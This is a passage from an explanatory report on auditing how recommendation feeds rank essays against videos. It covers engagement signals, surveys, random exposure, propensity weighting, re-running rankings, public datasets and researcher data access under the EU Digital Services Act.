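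Users can also easily abuse controls. A 2019 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that Twitter users reported and hid posts to help their own accounts or causes. Some platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count or by giving each user a trust score. Facebook found that negative reactions identified low-quality sources well when they came from a diverse set of users, who are harder to organise than a single group.

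User controls such as a hide button mostly measure annoyance. If users hide 0.1% of essays and 0.3% of videos, the essays annoy them less, but users might also find the essays too dull to bother hiding.

### Working outward from one trusted signal

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) makes more ambitious use of a user control, the "See less often" option on Twitter notifications. It treats value as a hidden yes or no, and assumes that a user who taps this option did not value the notification. The tap serves as an anchor for estimating the probability that a user valued a notification, given her other actions on it.

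A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose users value half of their notifications and tap "See less often" on 1% of all notifications. Every tap falls on the half they don't value, so the rate there is 2%. If the rate is 0.2% among notifications that users reply to, then

Share of replies to notifications they didn't value = 0.2% ÷ 2% = 10%

and a reply means a 90% chance of value.

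The same calculation goes wrong for clicks, because people often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. If users tap "See less often" after 3% of clicks, the formula gives a 150% chance that they did not value the notification, and so a minus 50% chance that they did. Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem in their simplest model, where almost all of the estimates were negative. They fixed it by letting the chance of a tap on "See less often" depend on whether the user had opened the notification.

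This required a separate estimate of how likely users were to value a notification they clicked on. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users clicked on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, then 100 chosen notifications would get 10 clicks, of which 3.5 would be on the 50 that users didn't value. The other 6.5 would be on notifications they did value, so there would be a 65% chance that a user valued a chosen notification they clicked on.

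Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated the same figure for clicks from three days of real data. They estimated a 77% chance that a user valued a tweet if they watched its video, 84% if they followed a link, 93% if they replied, and 95% if they stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds. The last figure is encouraging for content like the pensions essay, because staying to read counts for slightly more than replying.

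But the comparison with random notifications makes the yardstick depend on clicks again. As the researchers acknowledge, if Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, the notifications it chose would get more clicks whether or not users valued those notifications more. The researchers also warn that choosing an anchor requires research into why people behave as they do. For instance, "Favorite" would be a poor anchor because some people use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

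The anchor also defines what counts as value. Someone who sends a furious reply to a tweet may not want to see fewer like it, and the method would then count the tweet as valued. The researchers checked whether the estimates came out in a sensible order but did not compare them with survey answers, though they list that comparison among the checks a platform should make. An assessor comparing types of content would also need to check that "See less often" means the same thing for each type. If people hide irritating videos but ignore dull lectures, the method will overrate lectures.

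### Whether people come back

Return visits seem harder to fake than a click, since people usually give up on a service that keeps disappointing them. The difficulty is that impulse can bring people back too. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate the two motives by how long they last. In their model, each visit raises the rate of later visits in two ways:

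Rate of visits = base rate + impulse boosts + value boosts

Both boosts fade, but the impulse boost fades faster, at a rate of 4 in the main simulations compared with 1 for the value boost. If the two boosts lead to the same number of extra visits in the long run, the impulse boost is four times as strong as the value boost right after a visit but only a fifth as strong one unit of time later. A video would therefore count as tempting if it brings someone back within the hour but not the next week, and as valuable if its effect lasts.

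Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the two boosts if they fade at different rates and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. In simulations, recommendations based on the estimated value boost gave the user the most value possible. Recommendations based on impulse and value together gave only about half as much when the two were even slightly opposed. When both boosts faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them.

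All of this evidence comes from data the researchers generated from their own model. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. A platform could pool similar users, as the paper suggests, but it would first have to know which users value the same things. Real feeds also react to every visit, which breaks a condition of the proof.

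The method's biggest weakness is its assumption that impulse fades quickly. The paper doesn't model long-term addiction, in which a harmful habit would look like lasting value. After the campaign with celebrity clips on the Chinese video platform, some people's use stayed higher for weeks, and this method could count that as value even for those who wished they had gone to sleep. It could also miss the value of the pensions essay, because a reader who has sorted out her retirement has one less reason to open the app.

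Agarwal and colleagues answer that earlier studies found a positive correlation between value and long-term retention, so return visits should, on average, rise with value. That correlation may be enough for a company choosing between two versions of its feed. It is less useful for comparing essays with videos, because a type of content can be valuable without being habit-forming.

### Whether people say what they mean

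The obvious objection to surveys is that people say what sounds good. A user may report that essays are worth her time because she would like to be someone who reads essays. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes a related difficulty, that people often can't explain their preferences, but argues that they can still report them. For example, they can say which plate of nachos is better without knowing how they reached that judgment. This is a reason to ask users to judge a particular post rather than explain their tastes. The paper also recommends combining such reports with behavioural data rather than replacing one with the other.

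Misinformation is harder to assess with surveys. One practitioner reports that answers to most survey questions correlate highly with engagement but often negatively with objective measures of quality, and that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". They may be sincere, since someone who believes a false story about a vaccine thinks she has learned something. But value here means what she would want on reflection, and she would presumably want to know that the story was false. A survey can't give her that information, so the platform needs a separate measure of accuracy for factual claims.

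This can be true even though using predicted survey answers in ranking reduced views of misinformation in Facebook's test. If false posts are in the top 5% by engagement and the top 30% by survey answers, users still rate them well, but giving the survey answers some weight will move them down the ranking.

Platforms also choose their survey questions with results like this in mind. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms tried different wordings until they found one that correlated with their existing measures of quality, and former employees say that Facebook chose "good for the world" because it tracked measures of misinformation. A survey chosen this way is useless as independent evidence that the ranking is good, though the method may be a sensible way to build a ranking signal. An assessor should settle on the wording before seeing any answers, and ask the platform for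 the results of every version it tried.

Exaggeration affects a measurement of bias only if it differs between types of content. If people overstate the worth of everything by ten percentage points, the comparison still holds. But if they overstate essays by ten points and videos by two, the corrected shares of 64% for essays and 60% for videos become 54% and 58%, which puts essays behind.

Asking indirectly is one traditional way to reduce this problem. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that users' answers often differed significantly depending on whether a survey asked about their own anger at a post or the anger it might cause in others. But the second question is about other people's reactions, so a difference doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest. A better check might be for the platform to tell a random half of respondents that it will use their answers to choose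 their feed for the next month, and then do so. If approval of essays is lower in that half than in the other, while approval of videos is the same, some of the praise for essays didn't reflect what respondents wanted in their feeds.

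## Measuring the bias in a deployed system

An audit has to measure the gap between the share of places a type of content has now and the share it would have if the ranking system predicted every type equally well and scored each by how much users value it. Lerman asks researchers to measure behaviour, preferences and values separately. An audit also has to measure exposure, because even when users rate essays above videos in a survey, auditors can't judge the ranking without counting how often the feed shows each.

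Someone inside the company can estimate both shares and how much of the gap comes from each bias. They need a log of the candidates the system considered, some random exposure, survey answers, and permission to rerun the ranking under changed conditions. Outsiders usually have none of these.

### Fixing the content types first

The assessor should define the content types before seeing any results. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level even if no gap exists. Someone who can also change the definitions will find one sooner. For example, if an essay is defined as any post of more than 500 words and the gap is smaller than the assessor hoped, it's easy to justify raising the threshold to 800.

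A good definition relies on things people can check without seeing engagement figures, such as length, format and subject. Two people can label the same few hundred posts separately to see how often they agree. If they often disagree, some of the posts labelled "essays" are something else, which makes a real gap look smaller. The written plan should also name the survey question, the groups of users, the period and how positions in the feed are counted, since the top post gets more attention than the fortieth.

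*When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit of Kuaishou data by content category, keeps such decisions separate from the results by using data from different dates. In one experiment, the researchers used records from 8–21 April 2022 to choose which users qualified and records from 22–30 April to estimate the corrections. They did not use the data from 1–8 May until the final evaluation.

### Why the items already in the feed mislead

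The ranking system selects which essays and videos users see, and that selection can create patterns that don't exist among the candidates. The easiest audit, which compares items users have already seen, can therefore be misleading.

Suppose that of 400 candidate posts, 100 are both catchy and worthwhile, 100 are only catchy, 100 are only worthwhile and 100 are neither. Catchy candidates are then just as likely to be worthwhile as the others. The feed shows every post except the 100 that are neither. In the feed, half of the 200 catchy posts are worthwhile, compared with all of the 100 others. An assessor who looks only at the feed would wrongly conclude that catchy candidates are half as likely as the others to be worthwhile.

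Cunningham and colleagues give this warning about quality and predicted engagement, and add that comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't solve the problem. In a 2020 experiment, a chronological feed raised the share of "untrustworthy" content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the ordinary feeds also used measures of quality, which may explain the whole difference, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranking by engagement favours reliable sources.

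Comparing averages between types can also mislead. In the earlier example, cooking videos and lectures are equally good, but among items that score above 1.2, the average true response is 1.55 for cooking videos and 1.31 for lectures. The gap arises because the predictions for cooking videos are more accurate, so they spread further above the cut-off. Someone comparing these averages would wrongly conclude that lectures deserve even less than their 2% of places.

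Items that only just reached the feed are more informative. The system gave them nearly the same score, so if users say that 58% of the borderline essays and 49% of the borderline videos were worth their time, its scores for essays are probably too low. This quick test can detect observability bias but not predictability bias, because a borderline lecture and a borderline cooking video both have an expected response of about 1.2, even if few lectures reach the feed.

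### Showing some items at random

To learn about items that the ranking leaves out, the platform has to show some of them. It can reserve a small share of places in the feed, fill them with randomly chosen candidates, and survey users about a random sample of these items. The reserved places should also be at random positions.

Estimating the share of essays that users find worth their time to within 2 percentage points requires about 2,400 answers. If 2% of people answer, the platform has to ask the question about 120,000 times. If essays make up 3% of candidates and the platform draws evenly from all candidates, it needs 4 million random exposures. On a service where 100 million people each see 60 posts a day, that is less than a thousandth of the posts shown in a day. A small platform can use less traffic by drawing essays more often than other candidates, as long as it records the probability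 of each draw.

An audit that samples only from the candidates already gathered for a user, such as the 1,700 or so on X, tests only the ranking. If lectures make up 10% of eligible posts but 3% of candidates, their share fell before any model scored them for the feed. A second, smaller random sample from all eligible posts would show whether users would have valued the missing lectures.

### Correcting for unequal chances

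Inverse-propensity weighting lets an assessor use items that had different chances of being shown. It works like the earlier correction for survey response rates, except that each answer is weighted by one divided by the item's propensity, the probability that the platform would show the item to that user.

Suppose a user has 1,000 candidate essays. Half come from accounts she follows, and she would value 80% of these. The other half come from strangers, and she would value 40% of those, so the true average is 60%. For simplicity, assume she answers a survey about every essay she sees.

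| Source | Candidates | Probability of exposure | Essays shown | Essays she values | Weight | Weighted total | Weighted number valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts she follows | 500 | 50% | 250 | 200 | 2 | 500 | 400 |
| Strangers | 500 | 5% | 25 | 10 | 20 | 500 | 200 |

She values 210 of the 275 essays in her feed, or 76%. Weighting the essays gives 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which is correct.

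The correction depends heavily on the 25 essays by strangers. If she had happened to value two more of them, the estimate would have risen to 64%. Her 275 answers have an effective sample size of only about 91. Engineers sometimes cap large weights to make an estimate steadier, but here a cap of 10 would give 67%, which is too high.

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being shown. If a system always shows the 60 highest-scoring candidates, every other candidate has zero probability of exposure, so the ordinary logs contain no responses to those candidates that could be weighted. Random exposure gives each candidate in the pool a small, known probability of being shown.

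### Averaging value over groups of items

The assessor then uses the answers to estimate the average value of each type and coarse group of items, such as essays about money from accounts the user doesn't follow. Estimating a value for every post would require predicted answers, which would bring the model's errors back into the measurement.

A group's average is accurate to within about 5 percentage points with 400 answers, but only to within about 15 points with 40, a margin too wide for most comparisons. The written plan should therefore set a rule for merging small groups, so that the assessor doesn't merge them by hand after seeing which combination produces the largest gap.

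Group averages can't identify the best essay within a group. If the pensions essay changes more minds than a duller essay that gets more likes, this audit leaves the duller one ranked higher. That is acceptable when comparing groups, but the audit doesn't measure the bias within them.

### Running the ranking again

The assessor needs the full list of candidates for a sample of past requests, and every prediction, weight and rule that applied to them, to run a copy of the ranking system. The first run should use the original settings, to check that the copy reproduces the real feed. If essays had 12% of places in the real feed and get 15% in the copy, the copy is missing something, perhaps a filter or a rule against showing two posts by the same author in a row.

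Many platforms don't keep complete lists. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes a feed system for the shopping app Taobao. For each request, the system scores hundreds of candidates and stores only the 200 highest-scoring ones that the user did not see. The engineers also treat this cut as a quality filter, because they consider high scores more trustworthy. Their model's typical error is higher for what they call discovery items (0.368) than for the rest (0.325). The cut makes sense for their purpose, which is to give good candidates another chance, but an audit using this log would miss an underrated lecture with a low score.

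Once the copy matches the real feed, engineers can change it in two ways. The first is to remove the difference in accuracy between videos and essays. They retrain the model for videos on fewer labels until its R², corrected for luck, equals that for essays, then recalibrate its predictions. They lower the accuracy for videos because they can't invent the labels needed to raise it for essays.

Adding noise is a faster substitute for retraining. In the cooking example, the predictions for cooking videos have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.8. Engineers can add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.39 and multiply the result by 0.25. The multiplication restores calibration and gives the predictions a standard deviation of 0.4, the same as for lectures.

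To make the ranking reflect surveyed value, engineers shift all the scores in each group by the same amount, so that the group's average score matches its surveyed value. Suppose essays by strangers about money score 0.3 standard deviations below the average item but have a surveyed value 0.1 above it, with both figures on the scale of users' real responses. Engineers then add 0.4 to the score of every essay in that group, which leaves the order within the group unchanged.

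### Splitting the gap

In an invented example, these changes produce the following shares:

| Ranking | Essays' share of places |
|---|---|
| Current | 12% |
| Equal accuracy | 20% |
| Scores matched to surveyed value | 25% |
| Both changes | 31% |

The total gap is 31 − 12 = 19 percentage points. If engineers equalise accuracy first, the share rises from 12% to 20%, and matching the scores to value then raises it to 31%, so predictability accounts for 8 points and observability for 11. If they make the changes in the other order, the share rises from 12% to 25% and then to 31%, so observability accounts for 13 points and predictability for 6.

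The orders disagree because the two changes overlap. An essay just below the cut-off might reach the feed after either change alone, so whichever comes first gets the credit. Neither order has a better claim to be right, so the assessor averages them:

Predictability = (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7 points

Observability = (11 + 13) ÷ 2 = 12 points

Game theorists call this kind of average a Shapley value. Here it suggests that better predictions of likes would close less of the gap than better information about what readers value.

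The split also depends on how accurate the predictions for both types become. Suppose there are equal numbers of essays and videos, the average essay is 0.2 standard deviations less valuable than the average video, and the feed shows 3.4% of items. If predictions for both types have a standard deviation of 0.8, essays get about 36% of places. If both have a standard deviation of 0.4, essays get 24%, because the same difference in averages matters more when scores are closer together. The assessor should therefore report the accuracy that both types reached, and repeat the calculation at another level if the data allow it.

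### How certain the split is

The four shares depend on the survey answers, on which labels engineers happened to discard, and on which requests were sampled. To estimate how much the shares vary as a result, the assessor can resample users at random, allowing repeats and keeping each user's data together. Engineers then recalculate the survey averages, retrain or add noise, and run all four rankings again. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval for each share.

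In the example, the intervals might be 5 to 9 points for predictability, 8 to 16 for observability and 15 to 23 for the whole gap. Observability has a wider interval than predictability because it depends more on the survey. If the survey rates essays too highly, the 25% and the 31% will both be too high. Most of that error cancels out of the predictability figure, which includes the difference between the two percentages, but it adds to the observability figure.

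These intervals don't cover errors that every repetition shares. If people overstate the worth of essays, redrawing users will reproduce the exaggeration each time. The assessor can lower the essays' survey results by a plausible amount, such as eight percentage points, and see how much of the observability gap remains. The assessor can also split the videos into two halves at random and run the whole audit on them as if they were different types. A gap of more than a point or two between the halves would mean that the method itself produces gaps.

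### Confirming the result with real users

Running old requests again assumes that users and creators would have behaved the same way under the new ranking. A live experiment can test the new ranking on users. The platform could give each of the four rankings to a separate group, but the equal-accuracy version deliberately makes video recommendations worse, so a platform is more likely to test the version that matches scores to surveyed value.

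The test has to show whether the share of essays rises to about 25%, as the copy predicted, and whether users value what they see more than the control group does. If 13% of places in the feed switch from items that 50% of users value to items that 60% value, the feed's average rises by 1.3 percentage points. Detecting that rise takes about 24,000 survey answers per group. If the share of essays rises as expected but the survey results don't, the yardstick probably overrated essays.

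Each group also needs its own copy of the model, as in the test of random exposure. Effects can outlast the test, as Luo and colleagues found with the celebrity sleep reminders, so the platform shouldn't move the same users straight into another experiment.

### What public data allow

Researchers without a platform of their own can practise parts of this on public data. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Kuaishou inserted random videos into ordinary feeds. Each time the app prepared a list for a user in the study, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one randomly chosen video with a random draw from a pool of 7,583. This produced 1,186,059 random exposures between 22 April and 8 May 2022.

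The data contain 12 signals, including clicks, likes, viewing time and a "hate" button. Earlier datasets with random exposure were much smaller or less detailed. A Yahoo dataset had 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen items, and Coat had 4,640. The Open Bandit dataset had millions of random exposures but covered only 80 items and left out user IDs.

With KuaiRand's random data, an assessor can compare average engagement between categories without the effect of the ranking's selection. An assessor can also train a model on the ordinary data and test its accuracy for each category on the random data. But the dataset has no survey answers, so it provides no measure of value. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) adds that it also lacks Kuaishou's ranking scores and the order of its recommendations. An assessor therefore can't use it to measure how accurate Kuaishou's own model was.

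Even when the total number of random exposures is large, a single category may have few of them. A category with 2% of them would have about 24,000. If 1% of those led to a like, that would be 240 likes, and chance alone could move the measured like rate by about 13% either way.

The users are unusual too. Gao and colleagues started with more than 200,000 and kept the 27,285 who saw at least ten random videos. Because the app intervened per list, this filter removed most people who rarely opened it. *When Category Means Move* had to restrict the data further to compare the same users and videos across five categories, which left 12,472 users and about 468,000 random exposures. The paper acknowledges that its results can't be extended to the missing users without further assumptions.

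Gao and colleagues withhold the probability of intervention because it could reveal commercial details. An assessor can still compare the random videos with each other, since each had the same chance of selection. But without that probability, the assessor can't use inverse-propensity weighting to combine them properly with the ordinary recommendations.

Other datasets include items that users never saw. *RecFlow* (2024) covers 9.3 million requests over 37 days, with 1.9 billion samples from six stages of an industrial recommender. An assessor who can sort its items into types can look for the stage at which a type's share of items falls, which helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of the earlier search for candidates.

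*Not All Candidates are Created Equal* (2026) introduces ToutiaoRec, a dataset from the Chinese content app Toutiao. It would suit the comparison in this example well, because it labels each item as an article, microblog, short video or other format, and records ranks at every stage. But the unshown items from the ranking stage are a sample of ten per request from below position 50, which leaves out items that narrowly missed the feed. Those items would be the first to enter the feed if the ranking changed.

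*VK-LSVD* (2026) provides a large short-video dataset with a random subset of 1% of its users, but choosing users at random does not randomise what they saw. To split the gap, an assessor would need random exposure, complete candidate lists and survey answers from the same system. These datasets are better for practising the calculations.

### What outsiders can measure

One way for outsiders to measure exposure shares on a live platform is to create automated test accounts, also called sock puppets, that follow a script and record what the feed shows them. This method can't measure what users value, and the accounts' feeds may not resemble any real person's feed. In *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) warns that small differences in account settings, session length or starting content can lead researchers to very different conclusions.

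Test accounts are better for finding out how the system responds to a particular behaviour. Suppose 100 accounts stay on every essay long enough to read it, and another 100 do the same and tap "like". If essays make up 6% of later posts for the first group and 18% for the second, the system responds much less to reading alone. This supports a claim of observability bias, but it doesn't measure how many places essays lose across the platform. The accounts should all run at the same time, because the system may change from one week to the next, and each script should run on many accounts.

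Researchers can also ask people to donate the data that platforms hold about them, which EU data protection law lets users request. These records can show what real people saw, but Stravato Emes reports that exports are often incomplete. TikTok exports may contain only times and links, and once a link expires, researchers can no longer tell what the item was. Surveying donors, preferably soon after they saw the items, could add information about the items' value.

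A browser extension can record a volunteer's feed as it loads and ask them about individual posts. In the 2025 Twitter audit, people likewise rated tweets from their own timelines. An extension can also reorder posts for a random half of volunteers to measure how position affects what they read and value. It usually can't reach posts that the platform didn't send to the browser. If the page loads 50 posts, shuffling them gives a fair comparison among those 50, but a lecture ranked 300th never appears. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and desktop extensions miss what people do in phone apps.

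Outsiders can best estimate the exposure gap for posts from accounts a user follows, because they can sometimes reconstruct the full list of candidates. Suppose essays make up 40% of the posts from followed accounts but only 15% of those shown in the feed. Researchers show users a random sample from the full list, and users say 62% of the essays and 60% of the videos are worth their time. The feed then shows far fewer essays than these ratings would suggest. But the gap could come from poor predictions, unrecorded value or a low weight on the signals that essays produce. To separate these causes, researchers would need the platform's labels and predictions, and a way to rerun its ranking.

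| Method | Exposure shares | Value by type | Split between the two biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | For scripted behaviour | No | No, but they can test whether silent reading counts |
| Donated data | For donors, if the records list what they saw | Only with an added survey | No |
| Extension that surveys users | For volunteers | For posts they saw | No |
| Extension that re-ranks feeds | For volunteers, under both orders | For posts the page loaded, with an added survey | No |
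| Vetted access to internal data | Yes, if the regulator approves the request | Only if the platform has survey answers | Only with candidates, predictions, labels and a way to re-rank |

### Access under the Digital Services Act

The last row of the table depends on the EU's Digital Services Act, which has special rules for services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added Reddit to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 40 of the Act lets researchers ask a platform directly for data that is already public, or apply through a national regulator for data that isn't (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*).

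An audit of ranking mostly needs the second route. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what researchers can request, including individual users' exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and A/B test results. Platforms should also supply codebooks and logs of changes. They can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, although commercial concerns may justify tighter security.

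These records could show how many places each type of content gets and whether launch tests undervalued changes that helped essays. But a platform can object that it doesn't have the requested data, and Article 40 doesn't require it to have surveyed people about randomly chosen posts. The regulation also gives only data as examples, so researchers who wanted to retrain a model or run a new experiment would probably still need the platform's cooperation.

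European Commission guidance (2025) requires applicants to study systemic risks or measures against them, belong to a research organisation, and publish their results free of charge. An audit of pensions essays would probably not qualify, but an audit of whether a feed ranks reliable election reporting below less valuable content would have a better chance.

Few researchers have used the new route successfully. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Ireland's regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*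 (2026).

By 16 September 2026, regulators had still approved none, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. The notes also describe the platforms' catalogues of available data as superficial, which makes it hard for applicants to know what to request. The Commission opened a call for evidence on the Act on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

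Access to public data has advanced further, though often after a dispute. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the Commission had found X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one research organisation free access through X's API, a channel for automated data requests.

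The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July, including free access and permission for eligible researchers to scrape public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cautions that researchers still have to check whether X implements them.

Public data can help estimate how many essays and videos creators post, but not who saw them or which ones the system considered. Even that estimate may be wrong, because the data can be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of the content in Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's For You feed.

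Researchers who get internal data should check it against other sources. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that a Commission representative, Victor Alamercery, acknowledged this need at a meeting in Paris. For an exposure audit, volunteers could record their feeds with an extension while researchers request the platform's records of the same feeds. If the extension recorded 1,000 posts and the platform's file contains only 800 of them, the researchers should check whether the missing 200 are mostly of one type.

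### How an audit goes wrong

An audit can follow every step and still produce a misleading number. Most mistakes leave signs in the data.

| Mistake | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Defining types after seeing the results | The gap disappears with a slightly different definition or in the next month's data | Repeat the audit on new data with the original definition |
| Using too little random exposure | Two halves of the random data give very different answers, or a few large weights dominate | Report the effective sample size and collect more answers |
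| Choosing a yardstick that follows the favoured signal | Survey answers match likes closely, and the observability gap is near zero | Compare survey answers for random items that users did not tap |
| Mistaking a change in supply for a change in ranking | A type's share of candidates falls along with its share of places | Compare the two shares over time |

The hardest flaw to notice is a measure of value that tracks likes, because it makes the feed look fair. If the platform chose its survey question because the answers matched likes, ranking by the survey will barely change the order. To check for this, the assessor can look at survey answers for random exposures that led to no like, comment or share. If users say that 55% of these essays and 30% of these videos were worth their time, the survey is capturing value that those actions don't. If users say that almost none of these items were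 worth their time, the question may be measuring enthusiasm, and the assessor could try a different wording on a new sample.

Changes in supply can also produce a false alarm. Suppose that in a year essays fall from 25% to 15% of candidates and from 20% to 12% of places. Their share of places is 80% of their share of candidates in both years, so the fall in places doesn't show that the ranking has become more biased against them. The assessor should then look at the search for candidates and at what creators posted, including whether essayists left after an earlier change in the ranking.
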